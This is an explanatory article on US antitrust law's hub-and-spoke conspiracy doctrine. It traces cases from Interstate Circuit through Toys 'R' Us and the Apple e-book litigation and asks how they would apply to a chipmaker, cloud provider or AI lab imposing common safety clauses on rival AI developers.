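# Hub-and-spoke conspiracy risk when chipmakers, cloud providers or AI labs set common safety terms

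## What a hub-and-spoke conspiracy is, and the 1939 cinema case behind it

In United States antitrust law, which protects competition between businesses, a hub-and-spoke conspiracy is an agreement among competing firms that is coordinated through a company they all do business with, usually a supplier or a large buyer. The concept matters for artificial intelligence because many rival AI developers depend on the same few suppliers of chips and computing power, and a supplier may want them all to accept the same safety conditions.

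Suppose a chipmaker puts the same safety clause into its supply contracts with five competing AI labs, perhaps requiring outside testing before a lab releases a model above a certain size. The chipmaker has an agreement with each lab. The legal question is whether the labs also have an unsigned agreement with one another. Supply contracts are ordinary commerce, and courts mostly leave them alone. Courts are far more suspicious of an agreement among competitors, which can exist even if the labs never spoke to one another.

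### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the governing statute, declares illegal every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts read this as covering only unreasonable restraints, because every contract restrains somebody and a literal reading would outlaw most business. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, recently restated the law in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a case about hotel prices in Atlantic City. A plaintiff must show that the defendants made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably.

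The count of five or six matters because Section 1 requires an agreement. A firm acting alone does not violate it, however harsh its terms (Section 2 of the same Act deals separately with monopolisation). But an agreement need not be written down or even spoken. Courts require a "meeting of minds" or a shared commitment to a common scheme, and because outsiders rarely have direct evidence, courts allow a plaintiff to prove an agreement entirely with circumstantial evidence.

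Lawyers classify agreements by the parties' positions in the supply chain. A vertical agreement is between firms at different levels, such as a chipmaker and an AI lab, while a horizontal agreement is between competitors at the same level, such as two AI labs. The chipmaker's five contracts are vertical, and the possible sixth agreement is horizontal.

That difference largely determines which test of reasonableness a court applies. Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, which means studying the market and weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. A few kinds of agreement, such as those among competitors to fix prices or divide up markets, fall under the per se rule. The court conclusively presumes that these are harmful and does not consider justifications, because they almost always restrict competition and reduce output. Since the Supreme Court's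 2007 *Leegin* decision, vertical agreements have fallen under the rule of reason even when they set resale prices. The Third Circuit explained that a plaintiff who wants the per se rule in a hub-and-spoke case must therefore show that the competitors had a horizontal agreement with each other.

Not every horizontal agreement is unlawful per se, and an agreement to require testing does not set a price. But if a sixth agreement were proved, the chipmaker and the labs would no longer be judged under the rules that usually favor defendants.

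Both the Justice Department and private parties can bring such a case. The department can ask a court to stop the conduct, or can prosecute it as a crime. The Clayton Act of 1914 lets private parties whose business or property was harmed sue for treble damages, which are three times their proven loss. In a dispute over weedkiller, a jury awarded a family-run wholesaler $3.5 million, and trebling raised the award to $10.5 million. The Atlantic City plaintiffs are hotel guests who sued on behalf of everyone in their position. A lab that lost its supply because of the chipmaker's clause might sue, and so might business customers who paid more for AI services as a result.

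### A supplier's right to set its own terms

A supplier is generally free to choose its customers. Federal prosecutors indicted Colgate & Company, a maker of soap and toiletries, for combining with its wholesalers and retailers to keep resale prices up. According to the indictment, Colgate circulated price lists, warned that it would not sell to dealers who charged less, put offenders on "suspended lists" and asked them for promises of good conduct, which they often gave. In *United States v. Colgate & Company* (1919), the U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the dismissal of the indictment. It held that a manufacturer with no purpose to create or maintain a monopoly may choose its customers and "may announce in advance the circumstances under which he will refuse to sell."

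*Colgate* is narrower than its reputation suggests. The justices had to accept the trial judge's reading of the indictment. They concluded, with "some serious doubts", that the judge had read it as not alleging that dealers agreed to charge Colgate's prices. The judge had also noted that the retailers were not accused of agreeing with each other. So the case protects a supplier who announces terms and refuses to sell to those who reject them. It leaves open whether a supplier is still protected after obtaining promises to follow its terms.

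In 1960, the Supreme Court treated the drug maker Parke, Davis & Co. as the organiser of a conspiracy because it had gone beyond announcing a policy. The company had enlisted wholesalers to cut off discounters and had brought retailers together to stop advertising low prices.

The U.S. Supreme Court gave a fuller answer in *Monsanto Co. v. Spray-Rite Service Corp.* (1984). Spray-Rite was a wholesaler that bought in bulk and sold cheaply. In 1968 Monsanto, a herbicide maker, declined to renew Spray-Rite's distributorship after other distributors had complained repeatedly about its prices. A lower court thought complaints followed by termination were enough for a jury to find a conspiracy. The Supreme Court disagreed, because distributors routinely complain about price-cutters and a manufacturer has to talk to its distributors to run its business. If complaints alone could prove an agreement,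 manufacturers would risk treble damages for ordinary management decisions.

A plaintiff must instead produce evidence that "tends to exclude the possibility" that the manufacturer and the other distributors acted independently. The justices explained in a footnote that the plaintiff must show that the manufacturer sought the distributor's agreement and that the distributor communicated it, not just that the distributor charged the suggested price.

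Spray-Rite met even this stricter test. A Monsanto district manager testified that the company twice approached price-cutting distributors in early 1969 and told them that unless they kept to the suggested price they would not get adequate supplies of a new corn herbicide. One of them did not assent. Monsanto complained to that distributor's parent company, the parent instructed its subsidiary to comply, and the distributor then informed Monsanto that it would. The justices also noted the timing: the threat came in the shipping season, when herbicide was scarce and a supplier had most leverage. (*Monsanto* treated vertical price-fixing as unlawful per se, the rule that *Leegin* later abandoned, but its test for proving an agreement is still good law.)

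Some of the conduct in the *Colgate* indictment now looks much less safe, because promises that a supplier asked for and dealers gave are close to what the 1984 *Monsanto* footnote describes. A clause in a signed contract is already an agreement between the chipmaker and the lab, so *Colgate* cannot take it outside Section 1. *Colgate* does protect the chipmaker's decision to turn away a lab that will not sign. Neither case establishes how a court should determine whether the five labs that signed had also agreed with one another.

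### The letter to eight film distributors

Courts still go back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. United States* (1939) on this point. Interstate Circuit was a cinema chain with 43 first-run and second-run houses in six Texas cities. It owned all but one of the first-run cinemas in those cities, which showed films when they first reached town. The exception was in Houston. Interstate generally charged 40 cents or more for a good evening seat. Independent cinemas showed the same films later, mostly for 15 cents or less, and often gave two features for one ticket. In the 1934–35 season Interstate paid the main distributors about $1.08 million in licence fees, while all the other cinema owners in those cities together paid about $370,000. An affiliated chain, Texas Consolidated, held a similar position in the Rio Grande Valley and elsewhere.

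On 11 July 1934 R. J. O'Donnell, who managed both chains, wrote to the local branch managers of eight distributors, which together handled about three quarters of the first-class feature films shown in the United States. Each copy of the letter listed all eight managers as addressees. O'Donnell set two conditions for continuing to show a distributor's best films at Interstate's top prices. When the distributor later licensed those films to other cinemas, it had to bar them from charging less than 25 cents in the evening and from showing the films as part of a double feature. He also asked for a 25-cent minimum in the Rio Grande Valley on films that had opened there at 35 cents.

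The branch managers had no authority to accept the proposal, and at least three discouraged it. They passed it to their head offices, and senior people from each company then negotiated with Interstate. All the distributors agreed to both conditions and applied them in Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston and San Antonio, except that one distributor licensed no later-run cinemas in Houston at the time. That season none of them agreed to the conditions for Austin or Galveston, or to the price demand for the Valley. Independent cinemas in the four cities had to raise their prices by 25 to 150 per cent or go without the most popular films.

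No witness testified that the distributors had agreed among themselves. The trial court inferred an agreement, and the U.S. Supreme Court, in an opinion by Justice Harlan Stone, upheld the inference. Stone began with the list of names at the top of the letter, from which every distributor knew from the start that its seven competitors were considering the same proposal.

He then looked at what each distributor stood to gain or lose. A distributor that imposed the conditions alone risked losing the business and goodwill of the independent cinemas, which could get films from its rivals, but if all the distributors imposed them, all could expect higher profits. The plan therefore needed nearly all of them to take part, and each had a strong motive to make sure that the others would.

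The size of the change was also evidence of an agreement. Distributors had usually set a minimum ticket price of 10 or 15 cents in their licences, and only three had restricted double features. Stone called the new terms a radical departure from the industry's previous practice. He wrote that it was hard to believe so many companies would have made such far-reaching changes without some understanding that all would join.

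Perhaps the most telling evidence was that the eight distributors accepted and refused the proposal in nearly the same places. If they had decided separately, one would expect their choices to differ. Stone could explain the outcome in Galveston, where Interstate had no later-run competitors. But he found nothing in the record, other than concerted action, to explain why the distributors accepted the proposal in four cities and refused it in Austin and the Valley.

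The distributors called as witnesses local managers, who swore that they had acted independently, but none of the executives who had made the decisions. The Court took the executives' silence as strong evidence against the companies. This part of the reasoning probably carries less weight now that plaintiffs can question executives under oath before trial.

### Accepting an invitation

Having found that the distributors had agreed among themselves, Stone went on to hold that such an agreement "was not a prerequisite to an unlawful conspiracy" in these circumstances. It was enough that each distributor knew O'Donnell was inviting joint action, knew the plan depended on cooperation, and took part. Competitors who accept such an invitation can be conspirators without any previous agreement if the plan would necessarily restrain trade, and they don't have to accept at the same time. The distributors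 also learned early on that the others had joined, and then continued the arrangement for two more seasons.

This passage gives a modern supplier the most reason for care. On its face, a company could join a horizontal conspiracy by accepting a supplier's proposal, if it knew that the supplier had made the same proposal to its rivals and that the scheme needed them all. Three years later, the Court went further in *United States v. Masonite Corp.* (1942). A patent owner had licensed its competitors one by one on terms that fixed their prices. Each licensee had negotiated alone and had wanted its deal whatever the others did. The Court still found a conspiracy, because every licensee came to understand over time that its contract was part of a larger plan. A firm that doesn't know of such a plan when it signs may therefore still be liable if it later finds out and carries on.

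There are reasons to be cautious about applying the 1939 decision to safety terms. The terms in that case concerned ticket prices, the classic subject of the per se rule, and were meant to protect a dominant cinema chain from cheaper rivals. The U.S. Supreme Court also held that each contract between Interstate and a distributor was unlawful even if the distributors had not conspired, because Interstate had used its control of first-run cinemas to force restrictions on its own competitors. A chipmaker whose safety clause does not protect it from competition is in a rather different position.

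Justice Owen Roberts dissented, joined by Justices McReynolds and Butler. He argued that a distributor could lawfully have given Interstate an exclusive licence, which would have shut the independents out altogether, so it made little sense to condemn a milder restriction that protected the value of a first run. Distributors already made later-run cinemas wait a set period before showing a film, and Roberts thought the new conditions were of the same kind. He also rejected inferring an agreement from what the distributors knew about their rivals. A distributor that knew its rivals would probably grant Interstate's demand had simply learned that it must match their terms "or lose the business of Interstate."

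Courts now regularly accept Roberts's last argument, that a firm has not agreed to anything if it watches its competitors and decides for itself to follow them. He was less persuasive on the facts. He considered the trial court's findings unsupported but saw no good purpose in analysing them in detail, so he did not explain why the distributors chose the same four cities. The antitrust scholar Barak Orbach argued in 2019 that judges and commentators have misdescribed the evidence for decades, and that it was too weak to support the result. Courts still apply the case as the majority described it.

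### Hub, spokes, rim and plus factors

The image of a wheel took hold in 1946 with *Kotteakos v. United States* and does not appear in the 1939 opinions. *Kotteakos* was a criminal case about a broker, Simon Brown, who helped many borrowers obtain government-backed housing loans with false applications. The borrowers had no connection with one another, and none cared whether the others' loans went through. The Supreme Court described the pattern as separate spokes meeting at a common centre, without a rim to enclose them, and found several small conspiracies instead of the single large one that prosecutors had charged.

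In the Texas cinema case, Interstate was the hub, the firm at the centre that dealt with each of several competitors. The distributors were the spokes, a word lawyers also use for each distributor's agreement with Interstate. The rim was the agreement among the distributors, which turned a set of vertical contracts into a single horizontal conspiracy. Brown and his borrowers formed a rimless wheel, in which the hub has many similar contracts but the spokes have no agreement with one another. The hub in Texas was a customer, whereas the chipmaker is a supplier, but the structure is the same. Courts have since found complete wheels with the retailer Toys "R" Us as the hub for its toy suppliers, and with Apple as the hub for a group of e-book publishers.

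Almost every dispute is about the rim, because anyone can usually read the hub's contracts. To decide whether a rim exists, courts look for plus factors, which are facts beyond similar behaviour that allow them to infer an agreement. The Third Circuit lists three types: a motive to conspire, conduct against the firm's own interests, and evidence implying a traditional conspiracy, such as signs that competitors exchanged assurances. It stresses that there can be others.

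The term is younger than the Texas case, but the facts fit it well. The distributors had a motive, since they could expect higher profits if everybody joined. Accepting the terms went against each distributor's separate interest, because doing so alone would have antagonised the independent cinemas for little gain. The letter with eight names on it came close to traditional evidence, since it let every distributor know what O'Donnell was asking of the rest without their having to contact each other.

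### What a plaintiff must plead

*Interstate Circuit* left some doubt about how much a plaintiff must show beyond parallel conduct by competitors. Faegre Drinker's *If It Takes Two to Tango, Do They Conspire?* (2007) notes that both that opinion and a 1946 decision on tobacco companies contained language implying that parallel conduct could sometimes prove a conspiracy by itself. But in *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), another cinema case, the Supreme Court held that parallel conduct alone does not establish an agreement, even when each firm knows what the others are doing. A cinema in suburban Baltimore could not get first-run films because every distributor reserved them for eight downtown cinemas. The suburban owner had shown that the distributors behaved alike but had no direct evidence that they had agreed to do so.

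This is because competitors often have the same information and face the same pressures. If a supplier raises its price, all its customers may raise theirs without conspiring. Similarly, five labs that badly need chips may all accept a contract clause each dislikes, because the alternative is to go without.

In *Bell Atlantic Corporation v. Twombly* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this principle to the start of a lawsuit. Regional telephone companies had stayed out of each other's territories and, according to the plaintiffs, had all obstructed new competitors. The complaint described this parallel conduct and asserted that the companies must have agreed on it. The justices ruled seven to two that this was too little to let the case proceed, because each company had its own reasons for acting as it did and the complaint contained no facts pointing to a prior agreement.

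The law firm Crowell & Moring sets out the resulting test in *Supreme Court Decision Raises Standard for Pleading Conspiracy Cases Under Section 1*. A complaint must allege enough facts, which the judge assumes to be true, to suggest that the defendants made an agreement and to make the claim "plausible on its face". Labels and conclusions do not count. The plaintiff need not show that a conspiracy is probable, only that there is reason to expect that discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions, will turn up evidence of one. *Monsanto*'s more demanding test applies later, when the plaintiff has that evidence and must show that it tends to exclude independent action.

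A plaintiff who fails this early test never sees the defendants' emails. If the plaintiff passes, the defendants face costly discovery and the threat of treble damages, and many prefer to settle. Plaintiffs do sometimes pass, as in *Starr v. Sony BMG* (2010), where the Second Circuit revived a complaint that accused record companies of fixing the price of music sold online.

Attaching five identical contracts to the complaint would not be enough for a plaintiff who sued over the chipmaker's clause. The chipmaker's wish for uniform terms explains the identical contracts, and so does each lab's need for chips. The plaintiff would have to add facts like those O'Donnell supplied in 1934, such as a message in which the chipmaker told each lab that the other four had received the same request, or a lab's statement that it would sign only if its rivals did.

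## Toys "R" Us: separate promises that depended on each other

Toys "R" Us executives testified about how they had carried messages between competing toy makers. In the Texas cinema case, the courts had to infer an agreement among the film distributors because no witness described one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, brought the Toys "R" Us case in May 1996 under its own statute but applied the standards of Section 1. In 1998 the commissioners decided, with one dissenting in part, that the retailer had organised a boycott among at least seven manufacturers. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the decision in 2000.

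### The retailer, the clubs and the 1992 policy

According to *Opinion of the Commission* (1998), written by FTC chairman Robert Pitofsky, Toys "R" Us sold about a fifth of all toys in the United States. Its share was between 35 and 49 per cent in 18 metropolitan areas and more than half in eight other cities. It bought about 30 per cent of the large traditional toy makers' output, and a Hasbro executive testified that Hasbro could not find other retailers to replace it.

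Warehouse clubs such as Costco and Pace charged members about $30 a year and sold goods straight from the shipping pallet. They marked toys up by 9 to 14 per cent, against roughly 30 per cent at Toys "R" Us. In 1989 Toys "R" Us found that most of the clubs stocked between 120 and 240 of the toys it sold, at prices up to 30 per cent lower. The clubs' share of toy sales was tiny, but Toys "R" Us expected it to reach 6 to 8 per cent by 1997. It also feared price comparisons because its business depended on looking cheap. It drew shoppers in with low prices on a few hundred best-sellers and made most of its money on about 4,000 moderately popular toys.

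Roger Goddu, president of merchandising at Toys "R" Us, wrote down a policy on warehouse clubs in January 1992. A club could have new or promoted toys only if it carried the manufacturer's entire line, and older toys had to come in special packs. Manufacturers had to show Toys "R" Us anything they made specially for the clubs before offering it to the clubs. The retailer explained the policy to each manufacturer separately, before and during the industry's Toy Fair that February.

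The policy was hard to apply, partly because nobody was sure what counted as a promoted toy. After long negotiations, the parties settled on a simpler rule that the clubs would get nothing identical to what Toys "R" Us sold. In Goddu's example, a Barbie doll cost $9.99 everywhere else, but the clubs could sell it only in a pack with two small dolls for $14.99 or more, so shoppers could not easily tell which store was cheaper.

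Ten manufacturers made agreements of this kind with the retailer. The commission found that seven had also agreed with each other: Mattel, Hasbro, Fisher Price, Tyco, Little Tikes, Today's Kids and Tiger Electronics. Together they made about 40 per cent of traditional toys, a category that excludes video games. The judge who heard the evidence had put fourteen companies in this horizontal agreement. The commission kept only those that had asked for assurances about their rivals and been satisfied with the answer. VTech, Binney & Smith and Sega had made similar promises to the retailer, but the commission did not include them in the horizontal agreement.

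### How the promises came to depend on each other

The manufacturers did not want to restrict the clubs. Mattel's sales to them grew 87 per cent between 1989 and 1991, while its total sales grew about 10 per cent. Two national toy chains had recently gone bankrupt, and the manufacturers were looking for ways to rely less on Toys "R" Us. Any company that gave up the clubs alone would also hand those sales to its competitors. Goddu testified that he was frustrated that manufacturers always talked about their competitors and resisted deciding independently of them.

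The retailer's chairman, Charles Lazarus, got his first firm promise in October 1991, when Mattel's chief executive told him that Mattel would not sell the clubs the same items it sold to Toys "R" Us. A Mattel employee wrote in a note of the meeting, "This was based on the fact that competition would do the same." This was a conditional commitment, meaning a promise to accept a term only if competitors accept it too.

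Hasbro's promise was similar. One of its managers recalled that, around the time of the 1992 Toy Fair, his supervisor explained that Hasbro would go along because its competitors had agreed to. The supervisor expected somebody to break the arrangement, and then "the door would be open" for Hasbro to sell to the clubs again.

Promises like these are worth little unless each company learns what the others have said, and Toys "R" Us supplied that information. Goddu agreed that he had passed such messages between Mattel and Hasbro, which Pitofsky summarized in Goddu's words as "I'll stop if they stop." At the Toy Fair, Toys "R" Us made a point of telling each supplier that it was talking to all the other important ones. Goddu told Hasbro's head of sales that Mattel, Tyco, Fisher Price and Little Tikes were taking a similar position. When Little Tikes asked about Today's Kids, its closest rival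 in large plastic toys, he replied that Today's Kids would also be getting out of the clubs, which the Little Tikes executive took as an assurance.

Once the restrictions were in place, the manufacturers watched each other. Michael Goldstein, another senior executive at the retailer, testified that Mattel called "all the time" to report toys from Hasbro or Fisher Price in the clubs. On 17 July 1992 Lazarus told Mattel's chief executive that Hasbro and other competitors had reported Mattel products there. Mattel then stopped filling club orders it had already accepted. Lazarus met Hasbro's chief executive later that day.

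That November, Fisher-Price staff found toys from Hasbro's Playskool division in a club and called Toys "R" Us. They understood from the call that the retailer would take care of it. Toys "R" Us summoned Playskool's head of sales to its main office, and Playskool's compliance improved.

These complaints allowed the retailer to catch companies that cheated. By passing Hasbro's complaints to Mattel and Mattel's to Hasbro, the retailer also let each company know that its chief competitor would keep to the policy if it did the same. Pitofsky treated the handling of complaints as a second horizontal agreement, to enforce the first.

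### Club sales before and after

The clubs' share of American toy sales grew from 1.5 per cent in 1991 to 1.9 per cent in 1992, then fell. The manufacturers' sales to the clubs fell much more steeply.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clubs' share of US toy sales | 1.9% (1992) | 1.4% (1995) |
| Mattel's sales to clubs | over $23 million (1991) | $7.5 million (1993) |
| Hasbro's sales to clubs | $9.5 million (1991) | $3.2 million (1993) |
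| Tiger Electronics' sales to clubs | $3.5 million (1993) | under $32,000 (after it adopted the policy in 1994) |

Mattel's sales of unmodified toys to the clubs fell from about $17 million in 1991 to nothing in 1993. Costco's toy sales rose by 51 per cent between 1991 and 1993, twice as fast as its total sales. They then fell by 1.6 per cent while total sales grew by 19.5 per cent.

The clubs' overall growth was slowing in these years, from 22.8 per cent in 1992 to 3.9 per cent in 1994, which might explain slower growth in toys but hardly a fall. The estimate of harm to shoppers is less certain. An economist for the FTC calculated that customers of Toys "R" Us would have saved $55 million a year if the chain had matched Costco's margin on its 500 best-selling toys. Pitofsky conceded that the chain would probably have cut prices on fewer than 500 toys.

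### Why *Colgate* and the retailer's power were no defence

Toys "R" Us relied on *Colgate*, arguing that it had only announced the terms on which it would buy. Pitofsky accepted that the case protects a large buyer as well as a manufacturer. But Toys "R" Us went beyond announcing terms when it asked each manufacturer for an answer and bargained with those that hesitated. It also inspected and approved the special packs before the clubs saw them. In a dispute over an air hockey game that Mattel had shipped to a club, Toys "R" Us withheld more than $540,000 it owed Mattel, and the two companies eventually split the cost of the retailer's price cut. The FTC noted in its *Brief for the Respondent* that Toys "R" Us no longer contested the ten vertical agreements by the time of the appeal.

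Toys "R" Us contested the alleged horizontal agreement among the manufacturers with a serious argument. It said that each manufacturer had to choose between its biggest customer and some much smaller ones, and would naturally choose the biggest. If every manufacturer had that reason to give in, their similar behaviour did not prove that they had agreed with one another.

Pitofsky answered that courts had long held that a company pressed into an anticompetitive agreement against its better judgment is still a party to it. He spent longer on the facts, because if the threat alone had been enough, the manufacturers would not have needed to agree. Mattel and Hasbro were not sure that Toys "R" Us would carry out the threat. A toy store without Barbie would lose customers too, and Mattel's chief executive thought the retailer needed Mattel as much as Mattel needed it.

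The FTC's lawyers told the appeals court that this doubt mattered because the worst outcome for a manufacturer was to stop selling to the clubs while its rivals kept selling to them unpunished. An assurance that the rivals would stop too removed that risk. Each manufacturer would have preferred to sell to everybody, but if it had to restrict sales to the clubs, it was much better off if its rivals did the same.

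In Canada, where Toys "R" Us faced a strong competitor in the chain Zeller's, several of the same manufacturers sold Costco their full range. Pitofsky reasonably concluded that the American restrictions came from the power of Toys "R" Us, not from any objection the manufacturers had to warehouse clubs. But the comparison doesn't show whether the manufacturers gave in together or one at a time.

### Swindle's dissent and the court's answer

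Commissioner Orson Swindle thought the manufacturers had given in to Toys "R" Us (TRU) one at a time. In *Opinion of Commissioner Orson Swindle, Concurring in Part and Dissenting in Part*, he agreed that the vertical agreements were unlawful but not that the manufacturers had conspired. He wrote that virtually all the evidence of a conspiracy came "from the mouths of TRU executives". The majority had devoted only one inconclusive paragraph to direct contact between manufacturers. There it reported, among other things, that the heads of Hasbro and Tyco had discussed their policies on warehouse clubs early in 1992.

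Swindle offered a simpler explanation. A manufacturer about to make a costly concession will want to know whether its competitors face the same demand, and a buyer that wants the concession will try to reassure it that they do. Neither requires the manufacturers to promise each other anything. He doubted that a maker of toddlers' toys cared what a maker of toys for older children did. He also asked why Toys "R" Us had to prod the manufacturers so much to keep them in line if they really had agreed to boycott the clubs.

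His last point is the weakest. Cartel members are often tempted to cheat, because each does best by cheating while the others comply, and Pitofsky read the lapses as a sign that the agreement went against each manufacturer's separate interest. The point about different kinds of toys counts somewhat against an industry-wide boycott, but less against the exchanges between close rivals such as Little Tikes and Today's Kids.

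Swindle's account of the reassurances is much harder to dismiss. Even Pitofsky accepted that an agreement would have been harder to infer if the retailer had only told each supplier that it was making the same complaint to the others. In his view, the retailer went too far by telling suppliers what their rivals were doing, suggesting that they do the same, and obtaining commitments on that basis. Some of the evidence also came from the manufacturers, including Mattel's note and the Hasbro manager's testimony. Swindle thought such statements might show only that a manufacturer had made its promise to the retailer conditional. That is a fair reading of Mattel's note by itself, but it is less convincing once the retailer has told Hasbro about its competitors' promises and Hasbro has given its own because of them.

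Judge Diane Wood (2000) explained in *Toys "R" Us, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* that the appeals court had to accept the commission's findings if a reasonable mind could regard the evidence as adequate. The court therefore did not decide which commissioner had the better view of the facts. Wood acknowledged that some of the evidence fitted the retailer's account and that reasonable people could differ, but the court had to ask only whether the commission's inference was permissible. The commission did not have to rule out every possibility that the manufacturers had acted independently.

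On that basis, the outcome was fairly clear. The commission was entitled to believe testimony that each manufacturer would accept the retailer's demands only if it was sure its competitors were doing the same. "That is a horizontal agreement," Wood wrote. She thought the evidence was, if anything, stronger than in the cinema case, because it included the communications that were missing there. The decision is therefore good authority that such evidence can prove a rim. It doesn't require another court to find one on similar facts, and a tribunal that shared Swindle's doubts and found no rim might well be upheld too.

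The court also approved the commission's order. One paragraph bars Toys "R" Us from passing one supplier's complaints, intentions or plans to another and so helping them reach an understanding about limiting sales to any retailer.

### What an AI supplier's files would have to contain

The comparison would hold only if the files of a chipmaker with a common safety clause contained evidence that the labs resisted the clause for fear of losing business to competitors that had not signed. The files would also need to contain messages in which the chipmaker passed one lab's conditional promise to a rival and came back with the rival's answer. There might also be later reports from one lab that another was breaking the clause, followed by the chipmaker's assurance that it had dealt with the offender. Those reports alone might not be enough, because Pitofsky left open whether suppliers' requests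 for enforcement could establish an agreement by themselves.

Without the conditional promises and the relaying, the labs would be closer to VTech or Sega, which restricted their sales to the clubs but stayed outside the horizontal agreement.

Toys "R" Us was a buyer trying to hold back its own competitors. A chipmaker that does not develop AI models has no such motive, but that makes little difference to whether the labs have agreed with each other. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy in two cases where the hub was a manufacturer, not a retailer trying to get rid of its own rivals. In *Parke, Davis*, which Pitofsky treated as a close precedent, a drug maker used one retailer's willingness to stop advertising discount prices to win over the others, then went back to the first and reported its success. In *United States v. General Motors* (1966), the car maker's dealers hired shoppers to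 find out which dealers were still supplying discounters, and General Motors used the results to bring those dealers into line.

The hub's motive matters more to whether the agreement is unlawful. Wood applied the per se rule because a dominant firm had cut competitors off from products they needed, with no plausible claim that this made the market more efficient. Toys "R" Us had argued that the clubs were free riding on its advertising and other services. But manufacturers had reimbursed more than $198 million of the $199 million it spent on advertising in 1994, and none of its documents mentioned free riding until the clubs threatened to sue. A chipmaker would be in a much better position if its records set out a safety reason from the beginning and it gained nothing from shutting a lab out. A cloud provider that sells its own AI models alongside those of its customers would find it harder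 to show that it had nothing to gain.

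## Apple and the e-book publishers: liability for the firm in the middle

Apple had plenty to gain from the contracts it offered book publishers in January 2010. It was about to compete with Amazon in selling e-books, and the contracts gave five large publishers a way to end Amazon's low prices. When the case reached the Second Circuit, nobody seriously disputed that the publishers had conspired with each other. The judges disagreed about whether Apple, which had organised the price-fixing among its suppliers but did not compete with them, faced the same strict rule as the publishers.

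### Amazon's $9.99 price

Judge Denise Cote of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York tried the case without a jury in June 2013 and set out her findings in *United States of America v. Apple Inc., et al* (2013). Amazon had launched its Kindle reader in 2007 and by 2009 was selling nearly 90 per cent of all e-books. It charged $9.99 for many new and bestselling titles, sometimes less than it paid for them.

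The six largest American publishers of general books were Random House, Penguin, Simon & Schuster, HarperCollins, Hachette and Macmillan. All six disliked the $9.99 price. Their new hardbacks often cost $30 or more, and they worried that readers would come to think of $10 as the proper price of a book. They also expected Amazon to eventually demand lower wholesale prices or sign authors directly.

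The publishers were already cooperating when Apple arrived. About once a quarter, their chief executives dined in private rooms at New York restaurants, without lawyers, and talked about Amazon. In 2009, four of the publishers delayed the e-book editions of popular titles or announced that they would, partly to press Amazon into raising its prices. David Young of Hachette passed a rival's confidential plan for one such delay to the head of Hachette's parent company and advised him to "double delete" the email.

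The delays encouraged piracy, and a Penguin study found that sales of a delayed e-book never recovered. Carolyn Reidy, who ran Simon & Schuster, told her superior that there was no chance of getting Amazon to change its pricing unless other publishers followed.

### Apple's offer

Eddy Cue, who ran Apple's online stores, met the six publishers separately on 15 and 16 December 2009. Apple planned to unveil the iPad on 27 January, and Cue wanted to announce an e-book store at the same event. He told each publisher that Apple would open the store only if the major publishers signed up. He also suggested prices between $11.99 and $14.99, which delighted the publishers.

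At the time, publishers sold e-books on the wholesale model, in which a shop pays the publisher a set price and chooses what to charge readers. Hachette and HarperCollins proposed an agency model instead, in which the publisher sets the retail price and the shop takes a commission as its agent. Cue rejected the idea in the meetings but adopted it within days. Apple would take 30 per cent, as it did in its App Store, and would cap prices so that publishers could not embarrass it by charging too much.

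Few people would pay Apple $12.99 for a book that Amazon sold for $9.99, so in early January Cue told the publishers that every other seller of new titles had to move to the agency model too. A week later, the draft contract no longer contained that demand, because Kevin Saul, an Apple lawyer, had found a clause that would have the same effect.

### The matching clause in dollars

Saul used a most-favoured-nation clause, which entitles one party to terms at least as good as the other party gives anyone else. Buyers often ask for one so that they don't pay more than their competitors. Apple's version applied to the retail price. If another shop sold a new release for less, the publisher had to lower the price in Apple's store to match.

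Cote illustrated the effect with an e-book that had a wholesale price of $13:

| Arrangement | Reader pays | Publisher receives |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon buys wholesale and sells at a loss | $9.99 | $13.00 |
| Apple sells as agent while Amazon still charges $9.99 | $9.99 | about $7.00 |
| Apple and Amazon both sell as agents at Apple's cap | $12.99 | about $9.10 |

A publisher that signed with Apple but left Amazon's terms unchanged would receive $6 less for each copy Apple sold, and retail prices would not rise. If it also moved Amazon to the agency model, it could charge $12.99 in both shops, but it would receive $3.90 less per copy than the $13 Amazon had been paying. Moving Amazon therefore made sense only for a publisher that cared more about raising e-book prices to protect its hardbacks than about its e-book revenue over the next few months.

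The publishers did care more about that. Reidy saw that Simon & Schuster had to change its terms with Amazon before Apple's store opened, or it would sell new releases through Apple at $9.99 and lose one of the main reasons for the deal. According to a memo by one of his British colleagues, Cue later told them that "any decent MFN [most-favored-nation clause] forces the model".

But no single publisher could force Amazon to change. Amazon could retaliate by refusing to sell that publisher's books, and readers could switch to cheaper titles from other publishers. Signing with Apple was attractive only if a publisher expected enough of its rivals to sign too and make the same demand of Amazon. The film distributors in Texas had been in much the same position.

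In the Second Circuit's 2015 decision in *United States v. Apple, Inc.*, Judge Debra Ann Livingston explained how the clause helped the publishers coordinate. A publisher that signed it showed the others that it was committed to confronting Amazon, because it would be worse off if it backed down. Economists had already pointed out that these clauses can help competitors keep acting together by making it less worthwhile for any of them to stop. Livingston stressed that such clauses are proper in many other contracts.

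### Telling each publisher who else had signed

On 21 January Apple learned that Random House would not sign. It told the other five publishers this and said it would go ahead if four of them signed. From then on it kept them informed of how many had signed up. Cue wrote to Macmillan and Penguin that day that one contract was complete and two more were very close. Penguin wanted an assurance that three other publishers were signing, a conditional commitment much like Mattel's promise to Toys "R" Us. Two days later Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, told the parent company of HarperCollins that four of the six had signed up.

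Cue testified at trial that the publishers were all afraid of what Amazon might do, so he "just wanted to assure them that they weren't going to be alone."

Macmillan nearly dropped out of the Apple deal. At lunch on 20 January its chief executive, John Sargent, told Amazon that it could choose between the wholesale and agency models. At dinner that evening Cue told him that Macmillan could not offer Amazon that choice if it wanted Apple's contract. Sargent replied the next day that he might have to turn Apple down. Cue then called Reidy and Brian Murray, the head of HarperCollins, and urged Sargent to speak to both of them. Sargent did, and immediately after talking to Reidy he called Amazon to say that Apple's contract "required" him to offer only the agency model.

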